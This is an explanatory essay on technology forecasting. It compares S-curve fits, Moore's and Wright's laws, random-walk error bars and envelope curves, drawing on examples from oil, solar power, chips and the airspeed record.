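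Wagenvoort's method measures the bias and removes it. It takes the growth rate and noise level from the first fit, since both can be estimated fairly well from early data, and uses them to simulate many S-curves with known ceilings. If fits to the simulated curves give 40% of the true ceiling, the method divides the original estimate by 0.4. In simulations with 5% of the curve visible, the median corrected estimate was close to the true ceiling, and half of the corrected estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times it. The correction works only if the real data have the kind of noise that the simulation assumes.

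### Logistic or Gompertz

The main rival to the logistic is the Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality. Its differential equation has a different damping term:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* × *y* × ln(*L*/*y*)

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls by equal amounts for equal increases in *y*, whereas on a Gompertz curve it falls by equal amounts each time *y* is multiplied by the same factor. This small difference in the formula can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose a technology was growing at 40% a year when its performance was 1 and at 30% a year when its performance was 5. Both curves can match these readings exactly, but the logistic curve then has a ceiling of 17 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of 625.

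Later data would distinguish the two curves in this example. When performance reached 10, growth would be about 17% a year on the logistic and 26% on the Gompertz. But a forecaster at level 5 cannot choose between them from the two readings, and a third reading with ordinary noise may not help.

Logistic and Gompertz curves give closer estimates of the ceiling once growth has peaked. A logistic curve is symmetrical and grows fastest at its inflection point, at 50% of the ceiling, whereas a Gompertz curve reaches that point at 37% and has more of its growth still to come. If growth per year peaks when performance is 10, the ceiling is 20 on a logistic curve and 27 on a Gompertz curve.

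No single curve has fitted best in every comparison on past data. Wagenvoort cites work in which the logistic fitted American mobile phones and tractors better, but the Gompertz fitted cars in the Netherlands better. According to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), most curves of how innovations spread are asymmetrical, usually with a longer upper part. Wagenvoort's thesis compiled 120 historical cases, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and found that a curve between the logistic and the Gompertz gave the best forecasts, with its inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling. This is useful evidence about the typical shape, but the collection includes only cases where growth ran its full course, so we cannot tell from it how often a technology that is still growing will follow the same shape.

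Anyone who fits either curve assumes that a ceiling exists. Both formulas contain one, so the fit will return a value for it even if the data show no sign of slowing. The same is true of the S-curves that some forecasters have fitted to AI performance.

### Forecasts that growth was about to slow

Oil is the best-known case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and stayed below that level for almost half a century. World production kept rising, and other forecasters kept publishing new dates for its peak, which Sandberg and colleagues collected. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to believe in a ceiling, since the amount of oil underground is finite, but they could not tell how much of it future methods would make worth extracting.

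Fracking later raised American production far above the old curve. Modis treated fracking as a separate process with its own S-curve, and forecast that total American production would fall from about 4.3 billion barrels in 2018 to 2.9 billion in 2025. Production instead rose to nearly 5 billion barrels in 2025, about 70% more than he forecast. His fit to the fracking data was excellent, but his 30% margin on the ceiling accounted only for scatter around the curve, not for the chance that the curve was wrong.

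Logistic forecasts for epidemics and websites can be tested over shorter periods. A July 2020 journal article used a logistic model to forecast a worldwide total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. Sandberg and colleagues note that by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a study of Facebook's value, fitted a logistic curve to the site's user numbers and reported evidence of an "imminent ceiling". Facebook passed a billion users in 2012 and three billion in 2023.

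Forecast errors matter most for solar power, because governments and companies plan power stations and grids around the forecasts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, bases its projections on a detailed model of the energy system, not on fitted S-curves. But a projection in which the world adds the same amount of solar capacity every year assumes that total capacity has already reached its inflection point, just as a premature S-curve does.

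In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 GW for 2030, or about 10 GW of additions a year. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency has since raised its projections, but its 2025 outlook still included a scenario in which annual additions stop growing. That scenario counts only policies already in place, and additions average 540 GW a year up to 2035, about the 2024 level, because grids struggle to absorb the power, pv magazine reported. A second scenario averages 650 GW a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The world added 605 GW in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to the agency figures in pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That was also 12% above the lower scenario's ten-year average.

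The agency usually replies to its critics that these scenarios are not forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* likewise describes the outlook as exploring a range of possible futures, and Wagenvoort points out that the agency attaches no likelihoods to them. The reply is partly fair, because a scenario that leaves out future policies will come out too low whenever governments keep adding them, and this is not a mistake in the model. But if the projections are not forecasts, they cannot be scored, and they do little to help a planner who needs to know which future to prepare for.

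The agency publishes what it calls forecasts in a separate series. In the 2025 edition, it forecast nearly 600 GW of solar additions that year, which was almost exactly right, though the edition came out in October. It also cut its forecast for renewables up to 2030 by 5%, mainly because of lower solar additions, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It still expected additions to rise to 700 GW in 2030, as TaiyangNews reported. The agency has been wrong before, but a slowdown is quite possible this time, since China built 61% of the new capacity in 2025 and a change of policy there could flatten the world total.

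Correcting for past pessimism can also make forecasts too high. The bias correction in Wagenvoort's thesis puts solar capacity at about 9,000 GW in 2030, up from 1,850 GW in 2024. The world would have to add about 1,300 GW a year from 2026 to 2030 to reach that, more than twice what it added in 2025. If additions kept growing by 12% a year, capacity would reach about 6,800 GW in 2030. Wagenvoort presents the 9,000 GW estimate as a demonstration of the method and acknowledges that solar data are much noisier than the simulations in which the correction worked well.

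S-curve forecasts of renewable energy for 2050 hardly overlap. Modis expected wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste together to supply 5% of the world's energy, or about 11 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). Wagenvoort's median for solar alone is about 80 petawatt-hours, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. The two count energy differently, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. The top of Wagenvoort's range is 36 times the bottom, and a range that wide probably reflects what the data support better than a single curve with a narrow band around it.

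### When the ceiling comes from outside

S-curves forecast much better when the forecaster knows the ceiling, *L*, without having to estimate it from the data. For example, a product's market share cannot exceed 100%, and a disease cannot infect more people than there are. With *L* fixed, the forecaster only has to estimate the growth rate and the date of the inflection point, and early data contain a good deal of information about both.

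In 1971 the researchers J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry used this to forecast how new technologies replace old ones. If *f* is the new technology's share, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% means that

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. It rises in a straight line over time, so the odds grow by the same factor in every period. Suppose a product's share goes from 5% to 10% in two years. The odds go from 1 in 19 to 1 in 9, a factor of 2.1. If they keep growing at that rate, the share will reach 19%, 33% and then 51% at two-year intervals, so the product will take half the market about six years after the second reading. If the first reading should have been 5.5%, that will take nearly seven years. A 10% error in the data therefore moves the date by less than a year, whereas if the ceiling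 were unknown, data with a similar error could fit ceilings that differ tenfold.

However, 100% is only an upper limit, and the real ceiling may be lower because some buyers may never switch. Fisher and Pry warned that such "locked" parts of a market could stop a substitution before it was complete. If 40% of buyers in the example are locked in, the same two readings give a share of 41% after six years instead of 51%. This 10-point error is noticeable, but modest compared with the errors in forecasts that had to estimate the ceiling from the data.

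Forecasts of market shares have failed over longer periods. In 1977 Cesare Marchetti applied the method to the world's energy supply, and a few straight lines described the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas for more than a century. But coal and gas began to deviate from their lines, with the first signs in the mid-1960s. Supporters of the model expected the shares to return, and some were still using it unchanged as late as 2002, but the gaps widened. Modis, a long-standing advocate of logistic forecasting, concluded that the picture was "unquestionably no longer valid".

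Marchetti had a ceiling of 100% for each share, but measures of performance and cost, such as chip speed or the price of reading a genome, seldom have a limit within the range that matters to a forecast. A forecaster can sometimes take a limit from physics, but the supposed one-micron limit on printing chips would have been a false ceiling, and an S-curve fitted below it would have looked just as convincing as one fitted below a real ceiling.

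## Extending the trend with honest error bars

A forecaster who doesn't know a technology's upper limit can leave it out and assume that progress will continue at its past rate. Moore's law is the best-known example. Such forecasts are easy to make, but it is much harder to estimate how far off they are likely to be. Researchers began to measure this across dozens of technologies only in the 2010s, long after Moore's law was proposed.

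### Moore's two forecasts

The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. He had only a few data points, running from a single transistor in 1959 to chips with 50 or 60 components. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line through them to 1975, forecasting that the number of components per chip would double every year and reach about 65,000.

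Moore's graph showed how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the whole chip. The best number was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Beyond that he called the rate of increase "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change within ten years. He also calculated that 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers could already achieve, so his forecast did not depend on finer printing.

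The most complex chip of 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components. That was half of what Moore had forecast ten years earlier, but because his trend line doubled every year, he was off by only one year. Moore later said he had not expected much precision and had only wanted to show that the technology had a future. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him calling the forecast a "lucky extrapolation". It also says that in 1964 he heard Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predict that a single wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates within ten years, and thought this ridiculous because Fairchild was struggling to fit more than a handful. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, since a wafer holds many chips, but the trend line Moore drew a year later was a better guide than his sense of what was reasonable.

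In 1975 he asked where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the increase since 1959 into three factors. Multiplying the factors gives the total, and so does adding up their doublings:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device "cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 |
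| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean wasting less of the chip's area, for example on the gaps that isolated components from one another. It had contributed more than either of the other factors, but it was nearly used up. The record-holding memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes packets of charge from one location to the next and needs no contacts to the components inside the array. There was almost no wasted space left between its components, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He saw no such obstacle to larger chips or finer lines. Those two factors alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, and Moore forecast one every two years.

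Moore dated the slowdown about five years too late because he knew the plans of Intel, where he now worked. The company was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity of the one on the market, and its engineers were working on another four times larger again. Moore expected these chips to keep the industry on its old trend for a while. Then engineers discovered that packaging materials gave off alpha particles, which could erase a stored bit. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the larger CCD memories never went on sale.

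In the 1995 talk where he doubted that optics could get past 0.18 microns, Moore blamed "too much information" for his mistake in predicting that the number of components per chip would double every two years. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old trend and chip area had fallen only slightly behind, in an industry that had come to plan around the trend. The number of components had therefore grown slightly faster than he predicted, at very nearly the rate those two factors implied.

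### Splitting a trend into parts

Moore's approach works for any quantity that is the product of several others. When one factor reaches its ceiling, the forecaster subtracts that factor's doublings per year from the total to get the new slope. This helps because the ceiling of one factor may be clear even when the ceiling of the whole is not. Nobody in 1975 could say how many components a chip would eventually hold, but the gains from reducing wasted chip area had to end once no area was wasted.

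A technology's total cost is usually the sum of several costs, so the one that falls most slowly eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose a machine costs $100 installed. Half of that is for equipment that gets 12% cheaper every year, and half is for installation, which never gets cheaper. The total falls by 6% in the first year. After five years the machine costs $76, whereas a steady 6% annual decline would have brought it to $73, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. After 20 years it costs $54, whereas the steady decline would have brought it to $29, below the $50 that installation alone costs.

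In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found this pattern in wind power. They gathered about 20,000 data points on the costs of solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If both trends continue, electricity from wind will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will never fall below about $35. In solar power, the cost of modules and the other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and the same method gives $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

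A plausible reason for the difference is that much of the saving in wind came from building larger turbines, which are harder to put up, whereas solar panels have stayed about the same size. Baumgärtner and Farmer also removed the most recent years from their data, forecast them, and found no statistically significant difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. But they admit that two short global series are too few to validate the global part of their model. The $35 floor is itself extrapolated from a flat trend, and it would no longer hold if builders found a way to standardize installation.

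The cost of coal power has a firmer floor. As Farmer and Lafond point out, the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If everything except the fuel became free, the electricity would still cost about 40% of what it does now. Typical plants already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even a huge improvement in efficiency, to two thirds, would only halve the fuel cost.

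Each extra part adds another slope to estimate from the same short record. Baumgärtner and Farmer blame many failed forecasts of energy costs on models with too many parameters for their data, so they fit one model to all countries instead of one to each. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether a technological capability would advance in a given year. One used four measures of the capability's own history, and the other added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. The added indicators made the forecasts less accurate in most of the 19 test years, and the higher probabilities they produced were overconfident. Moore used only three parts, and he had a physical reason to think that one of them was running out.

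### How far the line is likely to miss

Moore drew single lines, with no indication of how wrong they might be. Farmer and Lafond set out to supply the missing error bars. They use "Moore's law" in a general sense, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year, and they treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + shock

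Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, and the drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change in *y*, which is negative when the cost falls. The shock is a random number that averages zero. Its standard deviation, *K*, measures the technology's volatility.

The more common approach fits a straight line through all the data and treats each year's departure from it as temporary, so after a year of unusually high costs it predicts a return to the line. A random walk treats the departure as permanent, so its forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average slope. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a year or two ahead. Its estimate of the slope is the average of *m* yearly changes, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by *m*. The years in between cancel out, so an unusual first or last year will tilt the whole forecast.

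Future shocks are the first of two things that can make the forecast wrong. Each year's shock has a variance of *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so their total variance after *τ* years is *τK*².

The second is that the forecaster does not know the true slope. An average of *m* past changes has an error with a variance of *K*²/*m*. This error pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large, or *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Past shocks, which distorted the slope, are independent of future ones, so the two variances can be added:

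error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the error in the slope is the larger of the two.

Take a technology with a yearly volatility of 0.15 and 20 past changes, and look ten years ahead. The bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.34. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 1.14 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.1 in cost. The same calculation for other cases shows how much a longer record helps:

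| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes | Slope known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.9 |
| 10 | factor of 5.0 | factor of 3.1 | factor of 2.5 |
| 20 | factor of 19 | factor of 6.4 | factor of 3.7 |

Solar modules have a drift of –0.10 and a volatility of about 0.15. A module that costs $100 today would cost $37 in ten years on the central forecast, with a 95% range from $12 to $115. Because the range extends above $100, the price could be higher in ten years than it is today, even after twenty years of steady progress.

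### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on 53 technologies, using only five past changes for each forecast, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years for costs tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. They added a parameter, *θ*, to account for this, and a value of 0.63 made predicted and actual errors agree at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. With that correction, the factor of 3.1 in the example becomes 4.6, and the range for the $100 module widens to between $8 and $169.

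Farmer and Lafond chose this value of *θ* to match the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated *θ* from the cost records themselves, the average was only about 0.25, too low to account for the errors. Something else, perhaps slopes that drift over time, may be adding to them. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. A forecaster can still use the corrected ranges, because they describe how large the errors were, whatever caused them.

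The method also explains their 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. With 33 past changes and 17 years to go, the central forecast is a fall of 82%, or 1.7 on the logarithmic scale. The corrected standard deviation is 1.03, so an unchanged price lies 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, and a normal distribution gives a 5% chance of a price at least that high. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend gives about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at about $0.26, in dollars worth slightly less, so progress was a little faster than the central forecast.

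Volatility differs greatly between technologies, and fast-improving ones tend to be more volatile. The next table applies the corrected formula to five of them, ten years ahead and assuming 20 past changes for each. The last column converts the error into time by dividing it by the average yearly progress:

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | 95% range, either way | Same error in years of progress |
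|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | –0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 12 | 5 |
| Hard disks | –0.58 | 0.32 | factor of 26 | 6 |
| Solar modules | –0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 4.6 | 15 |
| Milk (US) | –0.02 | 0.02 | factor of 1.2 | 10 |
| DNA sequencing | –0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 4,600 | 10 |

A forecast of transistor costs could be wrong by a factor of 12 and still be only five years off on the date. The range for DNA sequencing runs from no progress to twice the usual progress, mostly because its record contains one very abrupt change.

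### What the model leaves out

A random walk with constant drift puts no limit on improvement. The forecast cost keeps falling at the same average rate for ever, and the forecast range never narrows towards a limit. In the hindcasts, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, as one would expect if some technologies were approaching their limits. However, few of the records are long enough to test such horizons, so the evidence for limits is weak.

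The model also has no trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks happened in their data, so the measured errors already include their effect. They found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 changes, which suggests that most slopes were fairly stable. A forecaster can rely on these results for a technology that resembles those in the sample, but they can't show whether a particular trend is about to change.

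The sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. It leaves out the 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement. It also includes only technologies whose cost records happened to be available, and a product that failed is unlikely to have a 20-year cost record. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil crisis of 1973 raised the price of the raw materials. Technologies with long records also count for more, and American milk alone supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts under the researchers' counting rule. The researchers checked that giving every technology equal weight, or dropping half of them at random, did not change the general pattern, but neither check can correct for technologies that were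 never in the collection.

Tests on other data are fewer and smaller. Tsai and colleagues describe one that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later values fell inside the predicted ranges, although four years is a short test for a trend that had already lasted more than forty. They also report a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts with simple trend models for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had the opposite bias at long range, so a standard correction in either direction would be hard to justify.

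### Wright's law

Extrapolating over time treats progress as a function of time, while the main alternative treats it as a function of cumulative production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that he measured labour costs in particular. In his example, costs fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021). If the 100th aeroplane took 10,000 hours of work, the 200th would take 8,000 and the 400th 6,400. Each further saving of 20% requires building as many aeroplanes as have already been built.

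The general formula for this experience curve is

cost = *c*₀ × (*Z*/*Z*₀)⁻ᵅ

where *Z* is cumulative production and *c*₀ is the cost when cumulative production was *Z*₀. The saving per doubling, or learning rate, is 1 − 2⁻ᵅ, so a learning rate of 20% means that *α* is 0.32.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six such laws, including Moore's, Wright's and several more complicated ones, on 62 technologies. Wright's law performed best by a small margin, and Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison between Moore's and Wright's laws on 51 technologies, using the random-walk approach for both, and Wright's law was again only slightly better. When one law's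 forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

This result is weaker for Wright's law than it sounds, because the test used the true figures for future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction would add to the error in the cost forecast. If Wright's law is barely more accurate even with that advantage, a forecaster who only wants the likely cost in a given year has little reason to prefer it.

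Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year, which is the constant rate of decline that Moore's law assumes. Cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production fluctuates, since one bad year hardly changes a sum over decades. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing, which shows that when production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth of the cumulative total varies less than a quarter as much as the growth of production itself.

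For the same reason, past data rarely show which law is right. Milk is an extreme example. Its fitted exponent in their study is 2.6, which implies that milk becomes 83% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. At the industry's growth rate, one doubling takes about a century. It is far more likely that dairy farming improved for other reasons while production rose slowly, and that the fit attributes all of the improvement to production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* also warns that fitting costs to production alone attributes the gains from research to production. Causation can also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers, which raises production.

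### When production changes pace

The laws diverge once production leaves its old path. Suppose, as before, that cumulative production has been doubling every two years, the learning rate is 20%, and a unit now costs $100. Ten years later it would cost:

| Production over the ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | $33 | $33 |
| Stays at its current yearly level | $33 | $64 |
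| Speeds up, so that the cumulative total doubles every year | $33 | $11 |
| Stops | $33 | $100 |

A government deciding whether to subsidize a new technology needs to know whether costs fall with time alone or with production. If they fall with time alone, it can wait and buy later at a lower price. If they fall with production, waiting lowers the price only if someone else buys in the meantime, and a large early order lowers it for everyone.

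The Second World War is the best test so far, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons and not because they had become cheap. As a seminar notice from INET Oxford explains, production also rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative output and time did not move together the way they usually do. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, used a very large set of American wartime production data to separate the effects of experience and time. Each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. On that evidence, both columns in the table are too extreme. The midpoint between them on the logarithmic scale would put the unit at about $46 if yearly production stopped growing. But wartime factories were unusual, and the proportions could be quite different for a product that depends more on laboratory research.

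Other studies disagree about which law deserves more weight. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which experience curves did far better than time trends. They also cite 2016 work on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, a result that favours Moore's law.

Solar power may soon provide another test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law gives the $8 per megawatt-hour for solar in 2050. Wright's law gives between $12 and $15, depending on how quickly the world builds solar capacity. The difference is at least 50%, but it is still small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer call the choice of method an open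 question, and used Moore's law mainly because it was simpler.

Production may not be the right measure of experience. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* found that government orders to American aircraft plants during the same war raised productivity, but mostly in plants that were already short of capacity. A plant with spare capacity could fill a new order without changing how it worked.

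## Joining successive designs into one curve

Moore's law and Wright's law usually follow one kind of product as it gets better or cheaper, but some improvements are too large for any one product to achieve. People went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a satellite by changing machines several times, and the speed of each kind levelled off far below that of the next. A forecaster can draw a single line, called an envelope curve, over the records of all of them and extend it into the future. By one writer's account, this method gave the year of the first satellite four years in advance, but the same writer then used it to forecast near-infinite speed by 1982.

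### How an envelope curve works

Suppose three designs follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000. Each reaches half its ceiling 20 years after the one before, and each grows by about 35% a year at first:

| Year | Design A | Design B | Design C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 95 |
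| 50 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 953 | 953 |

An S-curve fitted to design B in year 40 flattens at 100. The best available performance has been rising tenfold every 20 years, so a forecaster who extends the envelope expects about 950 in year 60. This forecast is right because of design C, which the forecaster needn't have heard of. If nobody had invented design C, performance would have stayed at 100 and the forecast would have been almost ten times too high.

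The 35% has no effect on the long-run slope of the envelope, which is

growth rate = ln(ratio of successive ceilings) / years between designs

If a new design raises the ceiling tenfold every 20 years, the joined curve grows at an average rate of ln 10 / 20, or about 12% a year. A forecaster who extends the curve at this rate assumes that designs nobody has invented yet will arrive about as often as past ones and raise the ceiling by about as much.

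The US Air Force did such work early on. Ralph Lenz wrote his master's thesis at MIT on the subject, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (Lenz, 1959), and in 1971 the National Materials Advisory Board listed him as a development planner at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Novick and Pardee (1969), two RAND Corporation analysts, reprinted charts from what they called "impressive work" at Wright Field, part of the same base, in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*. One chart shows materials for protecting a vehicle from heat between 1950 and 1970, none of which covers the whole range: copper blocks that absorb the heat, then molybdenum and beryllium, then plastics that burn away in a controlled manner.

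Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, defended envelope curves in print in the 1960s. He later argued from inertia in *Turning point*, saying that past trends are more likely to continue than to change (Ayres, 2006). The fuller explanation he had given in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) was that progress in a field stalls at a barrier, such as the lack of a strong enough material. Once someone gets past the barrier, research brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, until the next barrier. Accurate clocks for ships, for example, needed good spring steel, which was hard to make until the 1740s.

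This account convincingly explains why each design follows an S-curve. It gives much less reason to expect a straight envelope, because it doesn't explain why barriers would fall at regular intervals, and Ayres himself thought the timing of breakthroughs was very hard to predict. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO, Hetman expected envelopes to eventually flatten into S-curves too. Hetman also doubted that the method was progressing, because the literature had been repeating the same examples for a decade.

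### The speed record, machine by machine

One of those examples was the speed of travel. Popular charts often run a single line through machines that did quite different jobs, so it helps to separate them:

| Machine | Early mark | Later peak | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined aeroplanes | 26 mph (1906) | 469 mph (1939) | × 18 |
| Jet aeroplanes | 606 mph (1945) | 2,193 mph (1976) | × 3.6 |
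| Rocket aeroplanes | 700 mph (1947) | 4,520 mph (1967) | × 6.5 |
| Crewed spacecraft | 17,500 mph (1961) | 24,800 mph (1969) | × 1.4 |

The figures for piston engines and jets are official records, which require an aircraft to take off under its own power. The rocket aeroplanes didn't qualify because a bomber carried them up and released them. Lists of the airspeed record therefore usually end at 2,193 mph, although a rocket aeroplane had flown more than twice as fast nine years earlier.

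Piston-engined aeroplanes are the clearest example of the levelling-off. The fastest one in 1989 was only 13% faster than the one that flew at 469 mph in 1939. A new kind of machine can also start out slower than the old one, as early aeroplanes were slower than express trains.

Orbital flight doesn't fit a smooth curve. When Yuri Gagarin went into orbit in April 1961, he flew at about 17,500 mph, six times the previous record of about 2,900 mph. Orbital speed is a threshold, since a slower craft falls back to Earth. A smooth line through those years will cross 17,500 mph, but the date it crosses depends a good deal on who draws it.

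Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on whether AI progress will soon flatten as one training method succeeds another, divides the history of the airspeed record into three or four generations of engine. It says the last of these, ramjets, reached their limit at about 2,200 mph. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to squeeze the incoming air. The SR-71, the spy plane that set the 1976 record, had turbojets that worked partly this way at high speed. But an uncrewed American test vehicle powered by a ramjet had already exceeded 2,800 mph in 1958. The essay's other explanation for the plateau, that nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to build anything faster, is more convincing.

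### The curve of 1953

The method's best-known success is reported in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a 1961 essay by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer. According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a curve of travel speeds in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming. Officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

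Stine is the only source for this claim, and he wrote after the event. He was well placed to hear about the curve, because he worked closely with William Davis, a former chief of that office. The official history, *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), describes five major Air Force forecasts from 1945 to 1986, none of them from 1953. That isn't strong evidence against Stine, since a chart drawn to win an argument would hardly count as a major forecast.

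The 1957 forecast is hard to reproduce from the speeds Stine gives. He has aeroplanes reaching the speed of sound (Mach 1) in 1947 and twice that (Mach 2) in 1952, so speed doubled in five years. Orbital speed was another 3.7 doublings away, which at the same pace would have taken until about 1971. Measuring from 30 mph in 1903 instead gives a doubling time of nine years and a forecast of 1986. The officers must have bent their line steeply upwards or included uncrewed rockets. An American rocket had reached 5,150 mph in February 1949, and doubling that speed every five years gives the end of 1957. We don't know whether they did this, and it would be odd to take the starting level from rockets and the pace from aeroplanes. The correct date is less impressive than it sounds because so many different choices were defensible.

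The curve still compares well with what experts were telling newspapers and magazines. Judith Merril, who edited the anthology containing Stine's essay, collected several of their timetables in her introduction. The science-fiction dates come from Stine:

| Forecast | Person in space | Space station | Moon landing or trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction writers, extending a constant growth rate | about 1975 | – | about 2000 |
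| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, just after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| Stine, around the same time | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look* magazine's experts, start of 1958 | 1970–80 | – | 1990s |
| *Look* magazine's experts, January 1960 | end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | April 1961 | April 1971 | July 1969 |

When a satellite was already in orbit, Levitt and the experts consulted by *Look* predicted dates for the first person in space that were between 7 and 19 years too late. Two years later, *Look*'s predictions were nearly all right, but by then both superpowers were preparing to launch people. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, described the same habit throughout aviation. Engineers see formidable problems immediately ahead and "flinch from predicting ever-accelerating progress", so they imagine a barrier at which the curve will flatten.

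The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, because the 1953 forecast was for a vehicle of any kind and the experts' timetables were for human flight. Some experts were also less cautious. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun persuaded an editor at *Collier's* that piloted space flight was imminent, and the magazine began a series on it in March 1952. The curve was more accurate than general scientific opinion, but it added little to what rocket builders already believed.

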